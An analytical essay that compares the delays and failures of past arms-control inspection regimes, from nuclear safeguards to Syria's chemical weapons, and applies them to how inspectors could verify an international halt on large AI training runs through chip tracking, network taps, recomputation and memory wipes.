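The negotiators made the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty very difficult to bring into force by requiring ratification from all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors. At the time, the Chemical Weapons Convention was nearing the 65 ratifications it needed to enter into force, and neither the United States nor Russia had ratified it. Many delegations therefore wanted to make sure that the test ban could not start without the important states. Eight of the 44 had not ratified by 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

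The signatories built the network anyway. According to an anniversary book from the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the secretariat started in March 1997 with nine people. By early 2002 it had taken over the software from Arlington. It had 80 monitoring stations in 2005, and by late 2021 it had certified 303 of a planned 337 facilities.

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them. About 20 stations picked up the first, a low-yield test, when the network was only 60 per cent complete. But North Korea had not signed the treaty, and it announced its tests, so these detections do not show that the network can uncover a violation that a member is trying to hide. The network is clearly operating, and is probably more sensitive than its designers promised, but it has not passed the last test for a mature regime.

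It also lacks inspectors with a right to enter. Even if the treaty were in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to vote for an inspection, a strict "green light" rule. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres and, as a last resort, drill for radioactive samples. For now they can only practise, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). Lack of money also threatens the system, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

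Governments still think the approach is worth copying. Mayhew and colleagues expect a new UN group of scientific and technical experts, this time on verifying nuclear disarmament, to start work in 2027.

### When leaders decided first

| Political decision | Start of inspection or implementation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1991: UN Security Council resolution on Iraq | 14 May 1991: the first nuclear inspection mission begins | 41 |
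| 14 September 2013: American-Russian framework on Syria | 1 October 2013: inspectors reach Damascus | 17 |
| 24 November 2013: interim deal with Iran | 20 January 2014: the deal takes effect | 57 |
| 14 July 2015: full deal with Iran | 16 January 2016: the main limits take effect and sanctions end | 186 |

All four were quicker than the INF Treaty's 206 days, though in Iran the inspectors were already in the country.

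**Iraq.** Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The council assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April. The IAEA's first mission began on 14 May, although some lists date the inspection itself from the 15th. UNSCOM's first chemical inspection followed on 9 June, 67 days after the resolution.

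The IAEA already had inspectors and instruments, and knew part of the main nuclear site. UNSCOM had to borrow experts from governments, which may explain why it needed 26 more days. But its inspectors also had to prepare for leaking chemical shells, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of an existing agency. Both bodies relied on governments' intelligence and on coercion. Iraq had just lost a war, could not freely export oil until it complied, and faced the threat of further attacks.

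**Syria.** On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September it agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria submitted its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 27 September the OPCW's executive council and the Security Council both approved the plan, and an advance team arrived four days later. Inspectors watched the first equipment being destroyed on 6 October.

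The OPCW could send people so quickly because it had been training and equipping inspectors for 16 years. The number of sites was also manageable. Syria declared 23, and inspectors had reached 21 by the end of October, but fighting kept them from the other two. They worked during a civil war, but with the government's consent and protected by a deal that both Washington and Moscow wanted. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, 282 days after the framework.

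**Iran.** The intervals for Iran measure something different, because IAEA inspectors had been visiting its declared plants for decades. The interim deal limited enrichment in return for some sanctions relief. Negotiators settled how to carry it out on 12 January 2014, and it took effect eight days later. The IAEA could confirm the first steps that day, and its inspectors then visited the two enrichment plants daily.

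The full deal took longer mainly because it required more from both sides. The first 96 days, to 18 October 2015, gave governments time for legal and political review, including a contentious review in the American Congress. In the next 90 days Iran removed thousands of centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. A larger inspectorate could hardly have shortened either period. Iran had a strong reason to finish quickly because its reward was the lifting of sanctions.

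### What the fast inspections missed

Inspectors arrived in Iraq quickly, but Iraq had already begun to hide things. On 28 June 1991, 86 days after the resolution, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors tried to stop trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme.

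Iraq denied having made biological weapons agents until July 1995, more than four years after the resolution. It admitted putting them into weapons only in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, so when it later told the truth about some of the destruction, inspectors could not confirm the quantities. The inspectors left in December 1998 with important questions unanswered. An American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

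Syria had one week after the framework agreement to list its weapons, so nobody could check the list thoroughly before inspectors started work. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine gaps in the list, and Syria amended it many times over the following years. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun, and investigators later attributed it to the Syrian air force. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

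Speed was probably not the main cause of these failures. A government that intends to hide weapons will leave them off a declaration whether it has a week or a year to write it. Haste did put removing the declared weapons ahead of searching for others, but that may have been the right choice in 2013. About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals were removed from a country at war, and a long argument over whether the declaration was complete might have left all of them there.

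In Iran, the political timetable more directly affected how complete the inspectors' knowledge was. The 2015 deal came with a plan to finish the IAEA's inquiry into past weapons work by 15 December. The agency reported that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003, and its board closed the inquiry on the planned date, a month before sanctions ended. From 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The deal gave them a detailed view of current activity at the known plants, but left their account of the programme's past incomplete.

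South Africa in the 1990s differed from Iraq because it had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily. Mayhew and colleagues describe how it granted the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", which let inspectors reconstruct the programme's past and verify that the work had stopped. Inspectors in Iraq had similarly broad formal rights, backed by the Security Council, but South Africa's government wanted the inspectors there to find everything.

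## Which kind of obstacle cost the most time?

South Africa's openness was unusual, and most inspectors have had to wait for governments that were less willing to be inspected. The table below compares those waits. Brackets give the time since the previous stage, and a dash means the stage has no separate date. For Iraq, Syria and Iran, the count starts from the political decision.

| Case | First proposal | Start of talks | Signature or decision | In force | First inspection | First detection of concealment |
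|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Nov 1945 | June 1946 (0.6 years) | Oct 1956 (10.3 years) | July 1957 (0.8 years) | 1962 (about 5 years) | 1992 (about 30 years) |
| Open Skies | July 1955 | Feb 1990 (34.6 years) | Mar 1992 (2.1 years) | Jan 2002 (9.8 years) | Aug 2002 (0.6 years) | — |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Mar 1980 (11.6 years) | Jan 1993 (12.8 years) | Apr 1997 (4.3 years) | June 1997 (33 days) | 2014 at the earliest (about 17 years) |
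| INF Treaty | Dec 1979 | Autumn 1981 (about 2 years) | Dec 1987 (about 6 years) | June 1988 (176 days) | July 1988 (30 days) | 2014, disputed (26 years) |
| Stockholm Document | — | Jan 1984 | Sept 1986 (2.7 years) | Jan 1987 (about 3 months) | Aug 1987 (about 8 months) | — |
| Iraq | — | — | 3 Apr 1991 | 6 Apr 1991 (3 days) | 14 May 1991 (38 days) | 18 July 1991 (65 days) |
| Syria | — | — | 14 Sept 2013 | 27 Sept 2013 (13 days) | 1 Oct 2013 (4 days) | 2014 at the earliest |
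| Iran, interim deal | — | — | 24 Nov 2013 | 20 Jan 2014 (57 days) | Same day | — |
| Iran, full deal | — | — | 14 July 2015 | 16 Jan 2016 (186 days) | Same day | 2019 (about 3 years) |

The last column should not count as an obstacle, because inspectors cannot detect concealment until a country hides something. The INF Treaty's 26 years may mostly reflect how long Russia complied. Chemical inspections are certainly routine. The OPCW (2018) reported 6,032 inspector-days on chemical weapons and 3,139 on industry in 2017. But the best evidence that the inspectors can uncover a hidden programme is that they found gaps in Syria's declaration, and they did not find everything there.

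### Sorting the delays

The four regimes' waits for a first inspection add up to about 101 years. The next table divides that time into intervals, with a new one starting wherever the main obstacle changed. An interval is labeled with more than one obstacle if several were serious enough to hold up inspection.

| Interval | Years | Main obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1945–56 | 10.9 | Political and trust | Moscow wanted its own bomb, and Washington thought the inspections Moscow offered were too weak |
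| IAEA, 1956–62 | About 5.5 | Political | Experts drafted the rules in under three months, but the great powers preferred other arrangements |
| Open Skies, 1955–89 | 33.8 | Political and trust | Moscow feared spying, and Washington lost interest once it had satellites |
| Open Skies, 1989–92 | 2.9 | Political and trust | Moscow distrusted foreign aircraft, and other business interrupted the talks |
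| Open Skies, 1992–2002 | 9.8 | Political | Three parliaments had not ratified |
| Open Skies, 2002 | 0.6 | Technical | Aircraft needed certificates |
| Chemical weapons, 1968–80 | 11.6 | Political and trust | Armies wanted to keep gas, and Moscow refused inspectors |
| Chemical weapons, 1980–87 | About 7 | Trust | Moscow refused inspections it could not veto |
| Chemical weapons, 1987–93 | About 5.5 | All three | Negotiators had to define chemicals and procedures, while Washington feared for its secret programmes and wanted to keep some gas |
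| Chemical weapons, 1993–97 | 4.4 | Political and technical | Ratifications came late, and the inspectorate needed about two years to prepare |
| INF, 1979–87 | 8.0 | Political | The two sides disagreed about which missiles to allow |
| INF, 1987–88 | 0.6 | Political and technical | Ratification and preparation ran side by side |

The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*, the official list of ratifications, shows that Canada ratified the treaty four months after signing and Belarus after more than nine years. Technology can't explain the difference, because the same cameras were available to both. The label for chemical weapons in 1980–87 is less certain than the one for Open Skies, because the United States was also planning new gas weapons at the time.

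Adding up the labels gives a range for each kind of obstacle. The low end counts only the intervals in which it was the sole main obstacle, and the high end counts every interval in which it appears.

| Obstacle | Years, counting from first proposal (total 101) | Years, counting from serious talks (total 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1 to 11 | 1 to 11 |
| Political | 23 to 93 | 18 to 32 |
| Trust | 7 to 72 | 3 to 12 |

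Technical obstacles caused the least delay, counting from the first proposal. They were the only main obstacle in just one interval, the seven months that countries took to certify Open Skies aircraft.

Politics and distrust are harder to rank. Politics has the higher numbers, but the two overlap for about 65 years, 34 of them between Eisenhower's offer and Bush's. Coe and Vaynman would also assign much of the political time to distrust, since they think domestic opponents matter mainly because inspection is dangerous.

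Ratification offers a partial test of their view. If legislators mainly fear inspectors, they should be most reluctant to ratify the treaties with the most inspection. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 128 agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It compares the number of verification methods in each agreement with its "ratification gap", the share of signatories that had not ratified it, and finds no statistically significant relationship. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

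This counts somewhat against distrust as the main cause of slow ratification. But governments that fear inspectors may refuse to sign, or may weaken the inspections before signing, and neither would show up in the gap. The gap also doesn't measure time. Open Skies waited almost ten years to take effect, yet the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies* lists only one signatory that has not ratified it. Sánchez García and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably explains the gaps, but they did not measure domestic politics in their data, so they base this on earlier research and individual cases.

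### Starting the clock at serious talks

Much of the 101 years passed while nobody was really negotiating. The right-hand column of the table above starts later for each regime:

- **IAEA:** 1955, when, according to the IAEA's *Decisive Years*, eight countries began drafting the agency's statute.
- **Chemical weapons:** 1984, when the working group in Geneva got the task of writing a treaty and began the "rolling text" that it updated every year, as the OPCW (2020) describes.
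- **INF:** March 1985, when the two sides returned to the table.
- **Open Skies:** February 1990, when the Ottawa conference opened.

Politics still caused the most delay, but distrust no longer clearly caused more than technical work did. Distrust accounts for at most 12 years and technical work for at most 11. Nearly all the technical delays came after serious talks had begun, so their largest possible share of the total rises from 11 per cent to 31 per cent.

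Counting from the later start, when serious talks began, makes distrust look less important, partly because a government that is very afraid of spies doesn't begin serious talks until that fear has weakened. Hindsight also affects which talks look serious. The test-ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 can look less serious because they produced no inspections, even though they had expert conferences, detailed proposals and the personal attention of both leaders.

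### The regimes that nobody built

All four regimes eventually carried out inspections. Estimates based on them alone leave out efforts that never got that far, and so probably understate the delay.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and still has no inspectors 54 years later, which is already longer than the wait for Open Skies. Its members exchange information voluntarily and consult one another about suspected violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

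In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections through a protocol. By the summer of 1997 they were working on a draft with more than 20 articles. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and company secrets. Politics no doubt played a part, but the objection about catching cheats also suggests a technical problem, since inspectors had no quick and reliable way to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

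The table probably understates the technical share of the delay, because a regime may never start if nobody can build the instruments it needs, and its delay is then left out. But the table also omits the comprehensive test ban, whose sensors work but which has waited 30 years for ratifications. Including regimes that never started would therefore lengthen the political delays too.

Many arms control agreements do not attempt verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database, which date from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone other than the state itself can check its compliance. Below that, states report on themselves without an outside check, or only consult each other. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight.

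Tefera and colleagues call this a political choice. That may often be true, but some agreements, such as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, need no inspectors because each side can detect violations from outside the other's territory.

The count of new agreements by decade is stronger evidence that political obstacles caused the most delay. States made 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Satellites, cameras and sensors improved over those years, so the number should have risen if instruments had been the main limit. Part of the fall may have occurred because the treaties of the 1990s already covered many of the weapons that states were willing to limit.

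The zero also depends on what counts as a new verified agreement. For example, a 2006 treaty made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and requires its five members to accept IAEA inspections. Tefera and colleagues also seem to define their top level loosely. They describe it as checking by an independent body, but their examples include the INF Treaty, under which the parties inspected each other, and the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which had no inspectors.

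These Uppsala studies began at a research sprint in April 2026. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page, more than 20 teams worked online for two days, so the results are best read as first explorations of the database.

Another team from the sprint, Wan and colleagues, scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59 out of 100, its 2010 successor New START scored 57, and the INF Treaty scored 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19.

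The score combines six features, with the most weight on the number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access. Its creators chose the weights, but users of their online tool can change them and see how the ranking changes.

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had the same reasons and ability to demand strict checks. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has the fourth-highest score, fits this explanation poorly because only Iran accepted inspections. Heavy pressure on a weaker state can apparently also produce strict verification.

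The scores also show no sign that stricter inspection takes longer to set up. The INF Treaty scores 17 points higher than Open Skies, but its inspections started seven months after signature, while those under Open Skies took more than ten years to start. The number of parties probably mattered more. In the same database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, whereas multilateral ones use an international organisation's inspectors almost half the time. Two governments can lend staff to a new inspection agency, but a treaty with dozens of members may need a new organisation and has to wait for more ratifications.

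### Missing instruments behind political delays

A political delay can hide a technical one when both happen at the same time. While the Chemical Weapons Convention waited for ratifications, its preparatory commission held 16 sessions, set up a laboratory and an equipment store, designed a training programme and recruited trainee inspectors. If 65 states had ratified at once, verification would still have had to wait for this work.

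The histories suggest roughly how long technical preparation takes by itself. The INF inspectors needed about seven months, and the X-ray machine at Votkinsk started routine work 27 months after the treaty was signed. The chemical inspectorate needed about two years. The seismologists took almost six years to turn a redesign of their worldwide network into a working prototype. Even if political agreement had come quickly, technical preparation would still have taken between several months and several years.

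An instrument may also go undeveloped because nobody has permission to use it. This may have happened with nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022) reports that inspectors have collected samples typically containing about a gram of uranium for nuclear accounting since the 1970s. They began environmental sampling, which can detect less than a trillionth of a gram, only in the 1990s. A historian who studied only the disputes over access could easily miss how much the agency's instruments had improved.

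Inspectors in Iraq also lacked access, so better instruments alone would not have been enough. The 20-year wait for stronger safeguards was therefore mainly due to politics and a lack of trust, though technical limits also contributed and are easy to overlook.

Baker collected four explanations that experts have given for why the model agreement of 1971 did so little about secret sites:

- negotiators thought national intelligence agencies would find such sites and report them;
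- they thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear industry in secret;
- governments would not accept inspectors with broad access;
- the IAEA had no good way to find hidden sites.

Baker notes that the experts usually offer little or no evidence for these explanations. If the first two are right, negotiators misjudged the danger, and governments had no strong reason to correct the mistake until they saw what Iraq had built. That cause is not technical, political or a matter of distrust.

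### Does a strong regime have to start weak?

Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. IAEA inspectors started with research reactors and later covered countries' entire nuclear industries. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones, which mattered more to them. Baker thinks a limited system creates legal powers and precedents, and gives governments a chance to learn that they can tolerate inspectors while the stakes are low.

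In all three groups of Baker's cases (non-proliferation, limits on American and Soviet weapons, and test bans), the strongest verification system came after a weaker one. This could easily be a coincidence. If each group contained three or four successive systems and their strength had nothing to do with their order, the same pattern would still appear between 30 and 42 per cent of the time. If strong systems did always have to follow weaker ones, that would add years to any plan for strict inspection.

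The pattern is weaker outside the nuclear field. The Chemical Weapons Convention could build only on the Geneva Protocol, which had no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has been weak from the start. Even nuclear verification has not always become stricter. The American-Russian arms treaty of 2002 had no verification measures of its own, and New START dropped continuous monitoring at factory gates, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

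A weak first stage can also be very short. The Stockholm Document came only 15 months before the INF Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency* records five inspections under the Document in 1987, one of them by the United States. The American government therefore needed little or no practice before it signed the INF Treaty, which would send its inspectors to 130 Soviet missile sites.

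Governments therefore seem to start with weak agreements out of habit, though this is sensible when they don't yet know how much inspection will burden them. How much time they lose depends on how easily they can strengthen the first agreement. The IAEA's model agreement of 1971 was hard to strengthen because each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately.

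## What would inspectors have to check to confirm that AI training has stopped, and can they?

No treaty on AI training exists yet, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one. The institute is an American organisation that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. A technical body could update the inspection methods for all members, subject to an American or Chinese veto. This would avoid a weakness of the IAEA's 1971 model agreement, because members would not each have to accept a new protocol.

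With present tools, inspectors could confirm that a known data centre is switched off. They could not yet reliably confirm that a running one is doing only permitted work, and they would struggle to find small hidden clusters of chips.

### How much training the draft would allow

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would stop work on leading models but not all training.

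Inspectors cannot count operations in a building they do not know about, so the draft also requires governments to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is therefore:

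time in seconds = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 989 × 10^12)

At full speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost exactly two years to reach 10^24. No cluster runs at full speed all the time. At 40 per cent use, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. Scher and colleagues also arrive at a week and two years, but they assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their top speed, and run at half that speed.

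| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP at full use | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

The IAEA aims to detect missing fresh plutonium within a month. That would be much too slow for AI training, because 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run in little more than a day. Inspectors would have to watch large clusters continuously or have a record of what the clusters ran that the owner could not alter.

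The 16-chip rule also protects the main limit much better than it protects the limit on existing models, which is 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days at full use, or in six months at 40 per cent, so an undeclared cluster of legal size could break it fairly quickly.

### Three negative claims

To confirm a halt, inspectors would have to establish that:

1. nobody is hiding a large stock of AI chips;
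2. the declared data centres are not doing banned training;
3. research that would make training cheaper or more powerful has stopped.

The third claim is necessary because better training methods weaken any limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued, the 16-chip rule would have to tighten to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter.

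*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research institute RAND, splits the first two claims into three conditions that must all hold: declared work is what the operator says it is, known data centres have no spare capacity for undeclared work, and there are no hidden data centres. In Iraq, the IAEA met only the first of these conditions.

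Each of these claims is that something is absent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the field's main challenges. One hidden cluster would disprove the first claim, while any number of clean inspections would only make it more likely.

### Switching everything off, or allowing inference

The second claim would be easiest to check if all AI chips were off. Inspectors could disconnect the power and monitor the servers with seals and cameras, as the IAEA has long done with nuclear material. They would not need to see anyone's models, code or customer data. The rule would be as simple as the INF Treaty's total ban, because any AI chip found running would be a violation.

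Shutting down the chips would also deprive everyone of the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues therefore want to allow inference, which means running finished models. As a fallback, the owner of a group of chips would have to switch them off if the technical body could not verify what the chips were doing.

That fallback might apply widely at first. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, writes that governments that wanted a reliable deal in 2026 would probably need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that, until the technology matures, chips would need inspectors on site all the time or have to stay switched off.

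A shutdown is also easy to reverse. If a government expelled the inspectors and restarted 100,000 H100s, it could pass the main limit within three hours. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would put a banned run perhaps a decade or more away. Scher and colleagues decided against destruction because they think inspectors can track chips well enough to let people keep using them.

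Allowing inference creates the same difficulty that American inspectors had at Votkinsk, where banned and permitted missiles left the factory in similar canisters. Training and inference use the same chips and much the same arithmetic. They differ most clearly in how much the chips communicate. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up two bytes, groups of chips that train it together in the usual way have to exchange about 200 gigabytes of corrections after every step. A 1,000-word answer from the model takes up about six kilobytes.

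Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference to prevent training. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only slow connections between that group and everything else. Text could still get in and out, but the group could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code. But newer training methods need much less communication, so the approach becomes less dependable over time. The draft agreement would restrict research on such methods.

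Banning training but not inference also depends on models already in use being fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once a model could do a large part of AI research itself, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now do significantly better than people given the same amount of time on a research task that involves making AI training faster. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a halt agreed now might have to include checks on what people use running models for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

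### Which tools are ready

| Tool | What it measures | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips that firms make, sell, move and destroy | Usable now, but the record of past sales has gaps |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large buildings, waste heat and power use | Usable now for clusters of roughly 10,000 H100s or more |
| On-site inspection | Whether a building contains AI chips and whether they are on | Usable now if the host allows it |
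| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a data centre | In pilots |
| Recomputation | Whether declared work really produces the declared result | In pilots |
| Power sensors inside data centres | Roughly how much computation the chips do | In pilots |
| Memory wipes | Whether equipment still holds undeclared data | In laboratory tests |
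| Security built into chips | Where a chip is and what software it runs | Partly present in current chips, but not secure enough against states |

Baker and colleagues group most of these into six layers of verification: one built into chips, two that attach devices to them, and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. For now, a determined state could probably evade the first three, and it is unclear how well the three that rely on people would work.

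Their cautious optimism only partly applies to the draft agreement. They considered rules on using thousands of AI chips for several months, but the draft's main limit is much lower, since 10,000 H100s could reach it in 28 hours.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential to making them. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a declared site.

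This is the same kind of bookkeeping as the IAEA's material balance, and it has the same weak point, the opening stock. Nobody has a complete count of the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even good records could leave a dangerous gap. If a country owned chips equal to five million H100s and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing chips, equal to 50,000 H100s, could reach the main limit in less than six hours.

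Satellites and electricity data can reveal the larger sites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A site like that usually has its own substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could then visit any site whose power use did not fit its declared business, and they would recognise a large data centre immediately once inside. But no satellite would pick out 16 H100s, which use about 11 kilowatts, no more than a few electric kettles.

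Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 H100s to be very hard to hide, and think intelligence services can probably find clusters of about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. In their timetable, authorities register the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest only in the second year, but the treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The slower timetable seems more realistic, so a halt would probably begin with many small clusters still unregistered.

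The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Soviet Union wanted a similar veto in the 1958 test-ban talks, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single member a veto. The draft lets both countries use their own intelligence services, but if those services found a suspicious building, the draft would not guarantee that anyone could inspect it.

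Inspectors could also use a chip's response time to help confirm its location. A trusted computer nearby would send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need new chips, or a second processor added to old ones, with better protection against tampering. Until then, inspectors would have to count the chips in person and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any.

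### What are the declared chips doing?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to account for how the chips have been used. A data centre's owner declares all the work it has done, and inspectors check that the declaration is true and that too little capacity remains for a banned training run.

The remainder has to be very small. At full use, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The main limit is 0.3 per cent of that, and 0.03 per cent of what 100,000 H100s perform in a year.

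A **network tap** is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would turn the data into a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but changes completely if even one bit of it changes. An inspector could later demand the original data behind any hash, and if the owner supplied different data, its hash would not match.

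Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps inside the building are harder because the chips exchange much more data with one another than with the outside.

**Recomputation.** The taps only record what went in and out. To check that a declared job produced a given output, inspectors would pick outputs at random and rerun the calculations. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how two governments might do this without trusting each other's electronics. Beams of light would carry data between the two sides' machines, so they would need no electrical connection. The owner would bring the model and the user's request to a sealed room in the data centre, where each side would repeat the calculation on its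 own computer. Only a signed verdict would leave the room. This form of managed access resembles the information barrier that the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on for surplus weapons material.

Inspectors can rule out large amounts of cheating with fairly few random checks. If a share p of the work breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, that chance is about 5 per cent. After 300 clean checks, inspectors could therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the work broke the rules.

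*If you can't trust, then verify* points out that this number does not depend on the size of the data centre. That is true if the aim is to limit cheating to a fixed share of the work, but the draft's limit is a fixed amount of computation, and 1 per cent of a year's work by 100,000 H100s is about 31 times that limit. Inspectors would need some 9,400 clean checks a year to bring the possible violation below the limit. This is only 26 a day, so the number of checks should not be a serious obstacle.

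Making each check trustworthy would be harder. AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, and Baker and colleagues discuss how to control this variation. If one in a thousand checks of honest work failed for reasons like this, 9,400 checks a year would produce about nine false alarms, each of which could look like a treaty violation. The arithmetic also assumes that every piece of work has a chance of being picked.

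The method suits inference better than training, because an answer from a finished model has a clear beginning and end, while checking part of a large training run could occupy the whole data centre. Under a halt, inspectors would only have to recheck training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so this problem matters less than it would under an agreement that allowed large training runs under certain conditions.

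*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps and recomputation in a design that needs no chips trusted by both sides. The design is at an early stage, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invites readers to find the design's flaws on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

**Memory wipes.** Recomputation tests only the work an owner has declared. To help rule out undeclared work, inspectors could regularly make the owner erase everything stored on the equipment. A long training run has to store a partly trained model, which a wipe would destroy. The taps would record whatever the owner loaded afterwards.

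Inspectors cannot rely on the owner's word that the memory is empty. In *Memory Wipes*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its tests of one solution. The inspectors supply a starting value, and the equipment has to fill its memory with numbers calculated from it. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen places and allow too little time to recalculate them. If the answers are right, the memory must be full of those numbers, with almost no room for anything else.

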